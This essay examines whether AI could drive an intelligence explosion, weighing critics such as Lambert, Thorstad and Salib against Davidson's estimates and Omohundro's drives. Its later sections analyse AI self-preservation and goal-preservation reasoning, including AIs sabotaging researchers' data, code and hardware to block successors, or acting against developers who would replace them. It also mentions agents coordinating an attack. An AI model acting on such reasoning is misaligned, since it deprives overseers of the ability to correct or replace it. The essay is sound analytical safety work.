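Lambert's argument in *Lossy self-improvement* is mostly about people and organisations. He accepts that AI already helps build AI, and expects it to take over most of the engineering and then smaller research decisions, such as the settings for a training run. He doesn't foresee a comparable step after that, because finding a new approach to AI would require more original discoveries, or some way to get thousands of agents to work together.

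Lambert thinks the research that agents can do alone is too narrow. An agent can lower a model's loss on a test, but that doesn't always make the model more useful. The best researchers make many ideas work together in one model. In his view, over 90% of the difficulty of training after pretraining is in gaining the last 1 to 3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at something else. During his doctorate, from 2017 to 2022, there was great excitement about software that searched automatically for better model designs, but it never changed how he did his job.

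Extra agents would also help less and less. A researcher who goes from one coding agent to three or four gains a lot, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks for agents every day. Managers would still have to decide which projects got the chips. Lambert calls this a minor but permanent source of friction, and he doubts that companies will let AI spend billions of dollars' worth of computing power on experiments without people involved.

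Much of this depends on people staying in charge. A reader of Interconnects, the newsletter that published the essay, asked whether the friction was fixed or "just today's bottleneck". If AI can direct other AI systems, the number of tasks a person can think of no longer matters. The 1,200 OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack organised themselves through a message board, so large groups can coordinate on at least some problems without a human manager. But breaking into a company is probably easier to divide into separate jobs than research is, and success is easier to recognise.

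Lambert expects AI managers to run into the same problem soon, because copies of one model tend to come up with similar ideas. Tom Davidson and a co-author wrote a paper defending the possibility of an intelligence explosion, and the co-author disagrees with Lambert. In *Rebooting the singularity*, a discussion of the paper, he imagines a machine that can copy Ava, a talented researcher at a leading AI company. The copies would start with the same knowledge, but they could retrain and develop new ideas. A company that hired ordinary engineers instead would have to accept weaker and weaker candidates as it used up the talent pool.

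His critic in the discussion agreed that a few copies of Ava would be worth about as much as he claimed, but said that a company staffed only by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory", because nobody would notice the mistakes that Ava tends to make. How useful the thousandth copy would be is an empirical question, and the answer would also affect $\lambda$, the exponent for duplicated work in the growth equation.

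Evidence from research attempts supports Lambert on judgement, at least for mid-2026 models. Salvaggio reports that the agents Kirgis and colleagues set to work on two unpublished papers kept pursuing approaches that were clearly failing and made poor use of feedback. Kirgis and colleagues concluded that agents "can't hill-climb their way into choosing a set of candidate hypotheses", meaning that they can't find the right question by making small changes and watching a score. Better models might have better judgement, so Lambert would need a reason to think that judgement will improve much more slowly than coding did. The most plausible reason is that judgement is so hard to score.

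### What an AI can't practise inside a computer

Generating ideas is now extremely easy, so the hard part is finding out which ones are right. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, expect the bottleneck to move from proposing changes to testing them. Proof checkers can do the testing in mathematics, but testing in science requires observations and experiments.

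Some of the abilities that appear in arguments about extinction are much easier to test inside a computer than others:

| Ability | What a computer can score | What it can't settle alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | Whether a small model trains faster or scores higher | Whether the method works at full scale, until a company pays for the run |
| Hacking | Whether an attack works on a copy of the target software | What a real network contains and how its defenders react |
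| Planning | Results in games and simulations | How real governments and companies respond |
| Making money | Results on past market data | Whether customers buy, and how markets react to new trades |
| Persuasion | Whether another model finds a message convincing | Whether people do |
| Developing weapons | The predictions of physical or biological models | Whether the weapon works |
| Running factories with robots | Performance in a simulated factory | Breakdowns, accidents and missing supplies |

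A loop that relied only on computer-scored tasks would therefore improve unevenly, which would make superintelligence harder to reach. But an AI that was superhuman at hacking and AI research could still do a lot of damage, even if it was mediocre at persuasion.

Zenil and colleagues point out that an AI working without people can still learn from the outside world by reading instruments, running experiments and sending its conjectures to independent checkers. AI companies can also learn about persuasion and business from their customers. But physical experiments take time, and the AI can run more of them at once only if someone builds more laboratories.

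### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes a broader case that rapid improvement won't last. He rejects the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person. He points to a model in Bostrom's book in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18. Thorstad thinks a claim this ambitious needs very strong evidence, and that showing it to be possible isn't enough.

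Thorstad's main objection is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, it produced less than one. The research behind Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. An AI that took over the research would still be left with the harder ideas.

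Chip firms still kept doubling the number of transistors for decades by spending far more on research. In an intelligence explosion, better AI would supply much of the extra research effort, so the outcome would depend on how $\beta$ compares with $\lambda$ in Jones's equation. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing returns, so he treats diminishing returns as one reason to doubt an explosion rather than as proof against it.

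He also argues, using a version of Amdahl's law, that if AI can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. This is right if nine-tenths refers to running time and not to the number of components. This limit would be a serious obstacle to a thousandfold speed-up, but a tenfold speed-up of AI research would still be enormous.

Thorstad's argument about measurement is less convincing. He cites a survey that found exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs. He also notes that the number of transistors in the best circuits has grown about 33-million-fold since 1972, and few people would say that computers have become 33 million times as intelligent. But a linear gain on one scale can be exponential on another. If a Go program gains 400 Elo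 points a year, its rating rises in a straight line while its odds against a fixed opponent grow tenfold each year. Intelligence has no natural unit, so anyone who claims that it will or won't grow exponentially has to say what they are measuring.

Thorstad's criticisms of the opposing arguments are stronger. The philosopher David Chalmers argued that more intelligent designers would build proportionately more intelligent machines. He supported this by noting that Alan Turing helped to invent the computer, while the average person designed nothing comparable. Thorstad replies that this is one example from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so it can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of improvement. The same objection applies to METR's finding about Anthropic, which can't show what will happen after ten more rounds.

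*Rebooting the singularity*, partly a reply to critics such as Thorstad, distinguishes a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. It argues that the weak version is much easier to defend but almost as worrying for AI safety. It also uses data on machine learning progress and a new mathematical model to argue that very fast growth remains plausible. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk on the same dispute, calls the most extreme takeoffs highly improbable, but describes it as credible that self-improvement could change models' capabilities fast enough to matter for safety.

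Anyone who replies this way gives up much of what Good and the young Yudkowsky claimed, but can still argue that much of the danger remains. Karnofsky's scenario, for instance, requires only a great many human-level AIs. Thorstad's objections are strongest against growth over many orders of magnitude, and much weaker against a few years' worth of progress in a single year followed by a slowdown.

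### How much room is left?

Every technology eventually reaches a point where further improvement is impossible or not worth the effort. Ord compares this to exponential growth that turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which later flattens. But ability might rise by many orders of magnitude before the curve flattens.

In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimate that once AI can do all AI research, software efficiency could improve by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its effective limits. The final software would need between a millionth and a ten-quadrillionth of the computing power to get the same result. If efficiency kept tripling every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume it has recently, those gains would take about 13 to 34 years.

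Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that the explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years of progress into that time. They measure these years of progress by the recent pace from software and chips together, even though only the software improves in their scenario.

The upper limit is the most speculative part. Davidson said in a comment that he had asked various people how AI might become more efficient than the human brain and to guess how large the gains would be, then had others review the results. He accepted that the true uncertainty was far greater than the range in the model, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. The brain shows that human-level efficiency is physically possible, but we have no example of anything much more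 efficient.

Efficiency is also different from intelligence. *Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) distinguishes an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence and discusses possible limits on intelligence separately. With a million times the efficiency, a company could run a million times as many copies of the same AI. It could also train a better one, but nobody knows how much better it would be.

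A ceiling matters only if the process reaches it. If the exponent in the growth equation is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a year, diminishing returns would slow progress so much that even the lower estimate of the ceiling, a millionfold gain, would take a century to reach.

New chips could allow further gains after software reaches its limit. If software had improved by ten orders of magnitude, a thousand times as much computing power would bring the total gain in effective compute to thirteen. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes a software explosion from one in which AI also designs better chips, and from a "full-stack" explosion in which it takes over chip production as well. A summary of the paper gives a potential gain of 20 to 30 orders of magnitude before physical limits. It attributes this gain to each feedback loop, but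 that conflicts with the estimate of 6 to 16 for software, so the figure may be meant as the total.

Chips also have limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, packing more of them together creates dangerous amounts of heat, and a new factory costs billions of dollars. Firms can still build more chips when they can't make them smaller, but this takes land, electricity, materials and construction workers or robots. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect explosions that also involve improving or building more chips to start more gradually than a software explosion, though they might still become very fast. They also expect the gains to spread across many countries and industries, whereas a software explosion would probably concentrate power in one company or country.

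## Would an AI choose to improve itself?

The companies that train AI models decide when to build better ones, and they don't need the current model's agreement. In some versions of the extinction argument, an AI instead improves itself to achieve its own goals, perhaps against its makers' wishes. An AI like this would need a reason to change itself. Writers on the subject say that it would "want" or "fear" things, but the argument only requires it to act as if it did.

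### Why greater ability helps with almost any goal

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known case that an AI would choose to improve itself. He argued that a system which picks its actions to achieve a goal will look for ways to improve its own software and hardware, because those improvements last. For example, a better algorithm helps a chess robot in every later game, not just one. Self-improvement helps with almost any other goal in the same way.

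He doubted that people could prevent this. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, he said that an intelligent system would treat any barrier around its code as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it an aversion to changing itself, it might build other programs to do the work it couldn't do.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) made the more qualified claim that many kinds of agent are likely to seek greater intelligence, since better decisions help with most goals. But he thought an AI might not if it could rely on expert advice, or if the drawbacks of the extra ability outweighed the benefits. His example was the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. He thought the incentive to improve itself would be very strong for an AI with nearly unlimited goals and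 a chance to become the first superintelligence.

The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is less cautious. In it, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* states that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

### When improvement puts the goal at risk

Omohundro and Bostrom also argued that an AI would usually try to keep its current goals. Omohundro imagined an agent that loves books but, after a bad change to itself, wants to burn them. By its original standards, that outcome would be far worse than not changing. He therefore expected AIs to study themselves closely and to "deliberate quite carefully" before changing themselves.

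This gives an AI a reason to improve itself and a reason not to. Suppose that by staying as it is, it would achieve a share $a$ of what a more able version with the same goals would achieve. Suppose also that a version with different goals would achieve nothing that it cares about. If $p$ is the chance that its goals survive the change, it should go ahead only when

$$p>a.$$

The case for self-improvement is much stronger for an AI with enormous goals than for one with modest goals. An AI that wants to fill the galaxy with paper clips, and would otherwise manage 1% of what its successor could, should improve itself if the chance of success is above 1%. A chess robot that already wins 90% of the games it could ever win should refuse unless it is more than 90% sure of success.

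### Salib's argument

Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that most AIs able to improve themselves would have good reasons not to. Peter Salib, a law professor, starts from three premises of the usual case that AI threatens people:

- A system can combine almost any goal with any level of ability.
- Most goals give a capable system reasons to protect itself and gather resources.
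- It is very hard to align a system, which means making sure that it pursues the goals its maker intended.

None of these premises depends on whether the maker is a person or a machine, so an improved AI could threaten the original AI in the same way that a superhuman AI could threaten us.

Salib gives the example of an AI that makes paper clips and wants a more capable successor. If it tells the successor to collect steel, the successor may take apart the computers the first AI runs on. The first AI could instead give the successor a copy of its own objective function, the formula used to score it during training. But if that formula rewards each AI only for the clips it makes itself, the successor becomes a stronger competitor for the same metal.

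The first AI could avoid this by having both systems share a single score, or by retraining its own weights. Salib thinks both approaches would still fail, because a trained system may not care about the score. Training might have rewarded the first AI for bending wire into clips until it came to value bending wire. The successor might discover that casting clips in moulds is faster and come to value casting. It would make more clips, but the first AI would consider it a failure.

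This problem, called goal misgeneralization, occurs in real systems. In one experiment that Salib describes, an AI learned to collect keys and open chests in a virtual world that always had more chests than keys. Researchers rewarded it only for opening chests. When they put it in a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI can't simply copy its real goals into a successor. Training leaves those goals spread across billions of weights, and the AI may be no better than its makers at identifying them.

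### When is it still the same AI?

Readers of an early version objected that Salib had confused improving oneself with creating someone else, since a person who learns a new skill doesn't worry about being replaced by a rival. Commenting as petersalib, he answered that an AI faces the same risk whether it builds a successor or changes its own code. The resulting system may have different goals, and if it does, it won't want to change back.

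On this view, the AI only has to decide whether the new system will pursue the same goals, not whether it is still "itself". Bostrom had similarly suggested that for some purposes it might make more sense to identify an AI by its final goals than by its body, memories or personality, since software can move between computers, copy itself and exchange memories.

The kinds of change discussed earlier differ in how much they risk changing the AI's goals. A new model trained from scratch could have entirely different goals. Further training may leave some of the old goals in place, but it is hard to know which. In the scaffold, a better search tool probably wouldn't affect the AI's goals much, but new standing instructions or a different memory could change what the whole system tries to do.

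But Salib can't set identity aside completely, because he also thinks that many AIs will have goals that refer to themselves. Training usually rewards a system for what it does itself, not for what others do. If an AI wants to be the one that bends the metal, it matters whether it thinks its retrained version would be the same AI. If it does, it may welcome retraining but object to an exact copy on another computer, which would compete with it for metal. Salib's argument doesn't establish whether such an AI would see its retrained version as itself.

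### Which ability comes first?

An AI will hold back from improving itself only if it can recognise the danger, and it has no reason to hold back once it can align its successor. Salib therefore asks in which order AIs will gain three abilities: improving AI, recognising the risk of doing so, and aligning the result. The last column of the table gives his view of how dangerous the world would be if the order in that row were likely.

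| Order of the abilities | What the AI does | Danger at first sight | Danger if this order is likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve, see risk, align | Improves, then stops until it can align | Moderate | Moderate or high |
| Improve, align, see risk | Improves without stopping | High | Low |
| See risk, improve, align | Waits until it can align | Low | Low |
| See risk, align, improve | Waits until it can do both | Low | Low |
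| Align, see risk, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |
| Align, improve, see risk | Improves as soon as it can | High | Low |

Three of the orders go from high danger to low because they are likely only if alignment is fairly easy, in which case people could probably do it too. Salib thinks the third order is by far the most likely, because most people can follow the argument that a more capable AI might be dangerous, few can improve on the best AI, and nobody has solved alignment. Similarly, GPT-4 could explain the danger but wasn't much good at AI research. He predicts that progress will level off for a time when AIs reach roughly human ability, at least if they have any influence over it. On the Lawfare podcast, he said that if AIs learn to see the risk first, the danger from recursive self-improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story.

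Salib's ranking depends on what counts as self-improvement. He argues that an AI must understand its own goals before it can deliberately improve itself, and that this understanding is also enough for it to see the risk. But the Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own code and more than doubled its score without any step in which it considered whether its goals might change. Salib excludes tools that people use to improve AI if the tools don't understand their own goals, though he calls them a serious danger. Most of the systems that have improved AI so far seem closer to these tools than to the agents in his argument.

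A system may also be able to explain a risk without acting to avoid it. Today's models can describe the dangers of a misaligned successor and still write code to help train their successors.

### Could an AI align its own successor?

Salib concludes that aligning a successor would be roughly as hard for an AI as aligning AI is for us. This may overstate the difficulty. The AI could make thousands of copies of itself, change each one slightly and compare how they behave, which nobody can do with a human brain. Its goals may also be simpler than people's, which might make it easier to check whether a successor shares them.

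An AI that managed to align its successor with its own goals could still endanger people. If its only goal were to make paper clips, it could build a successor with the same goal, which would be more dangerous because it was more capable. Salib answers that if alignment were easy enough for an AI of human ability to solve, people would have a fair chance of solving it first. This is less reassuring if the AI can run millions of copies of itself and put them to work on the problem. Salib counts letting millions of human-level AIs coordinate freely as one way people could create something like a superintelligence, so his more hopeful scenario assumes that people don't allow this.

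### Would it care about surviving?

An AI that didn't value its own survival could still have Salib's reason not to improve itself, since a successor with different goals would not pursue what it wants. But Salib says in a footnote that an AI might gladly accept replacement by a system perfectly aligned with its priorities.

His argument doesn't apply to an AI that is indifferent to whether anyone pursues its goals in the future. An AI whose only goal is to finish today's task has little reason to protect its goals for next year, though it may also have little reason to become superintelligent. It might still improve its own code if that were the quickest way to finish.

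If many AIs could improve themselves, the least cautious ones might matter most. Suppose that 100 AIs each have an independent 2% chance of going ahead. The chance that at least one does is

$$1-0.98^{100}\approx 87\%.$$

Copies of the same model would tend to make the same choice, which would lower the figure, to as little as 2% if they always did. But with many different AIs, it isn't enough for most of them to refrain from improving themselves if a single one that does so can outpace all the others.

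### Are there improvements it could safely make?

An AI could get much more done without retraining by writing faster code, adding a calculator, keeping better notes or buying more chips. Salib accepts that running the same system on better hardware would be a fairly low-risk kind of self-improvement. He adds that it might require building a chip factory, which people would probably notice, and that thinking much faster could change what the AI cares about. But an AI could get some of the same benefit from more efficient software or rented computers, without a factory.

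Such changes might have large effects. Ord's growth equation can produce an explosion from more copies of an AI running on the same chips, even if none of them becomes more intelligent. Karnofsky's scenario also relies on there being many copies. If the copies shared a goal such as "more paper clips, whoever makes them", they wouldn't have to compete. As a group, they might still behave in ways that none of them intended, as governments and companies do.

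Schmidhuber's Gödel machine would avoid the risk by making only changes it could prove useful, but nobody can write such proofs for a language model. A less strict AI could accept changes that seemed unlikely to affect its goals, and each change might help it evaluate the next.

### What if its rivals don't wait?

An AI that stays as it is may lose to another that doesn't. If there is a chance $q$ that a rival or its own developer will replace it before it achieves anything, the condition for improving itself becomes

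$$p>a(1-q).$$

The chess robot needed to be 90% sure that its goals would survive. If it faces an 80% chance of replacement, a change is worth the risk when the robot's goals have more than an 18% chance of surviving.

The companies building AI know the argument that it might destroy them, and some of their leaders publicly accept it. They keep building it partly because they expect competitors to. If human-level AIs reasoned the same way, they might improve themselves despite a similar risk.

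Salib thinks AIs could cooperate better because there might be only a few of them at first, copies of the same model could predict one another's choices, and AIs could show each other their code. He also suggests the situation may be a stag hunt, a game in which everyone does best by cooperating but each player needs to trust the others to do so. That would make an agreement easier to keep than in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by breaking it whatever the others do.

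Showing the code would be of limited use for language models, though, because their intentions are in the weights. An AI that could read a rival's weights well enough to trust it might also be able to check its own successor's goals, which would give it less reason to wait. Bostrom was more cautious, writing that rivalry between superintelligences complicates their incentives in ways we don't fully understand.

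### Which versions of the extinction argument would this weaken?

Salib's argument would count most against the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2001, in which a single AI rewrites itself until nobody can resist it. That AI would have to be confident that its goals would survive many large changes, or be willing to risk losing them. Bostrom's route from skill at AI research to every other superpower would also be less likely if the AI had to choose to take it.

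This objection weakens the argument of Chan and colleagues much less, because in their argument companies automate research to get better models. A model that refused to help might slow its company down, but the company could retrain it or use another. Over time, this would favour models that help build their replacements, whether or not the replacements share their goals.

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 argument hardly depends on whether an AI would choose to improve itself. In their story, an AI called Sable holds off from improving itself for much the same reason that Salib gives, and humanity still dies out. Salib himself warns that AIs could hack, deceive people or control weapons without improving themselves.

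Salib's view of copies causes a problem for Karnofsky, who assumes that 300 million AIs would work together against us. If each AI wanted to be the one that reached the goal, they would have a reason to fight one another.

An AI with reason to fear its successors might also try to stop people from building them. Salib suggests that such AIs could corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code and damage their hardware, and that this sabotage might save humanity from superintelligence. But it would mean that people had already lost control of the AIs doing their research. An AI that expected its developers to replace it soon might also act against them while it still could.
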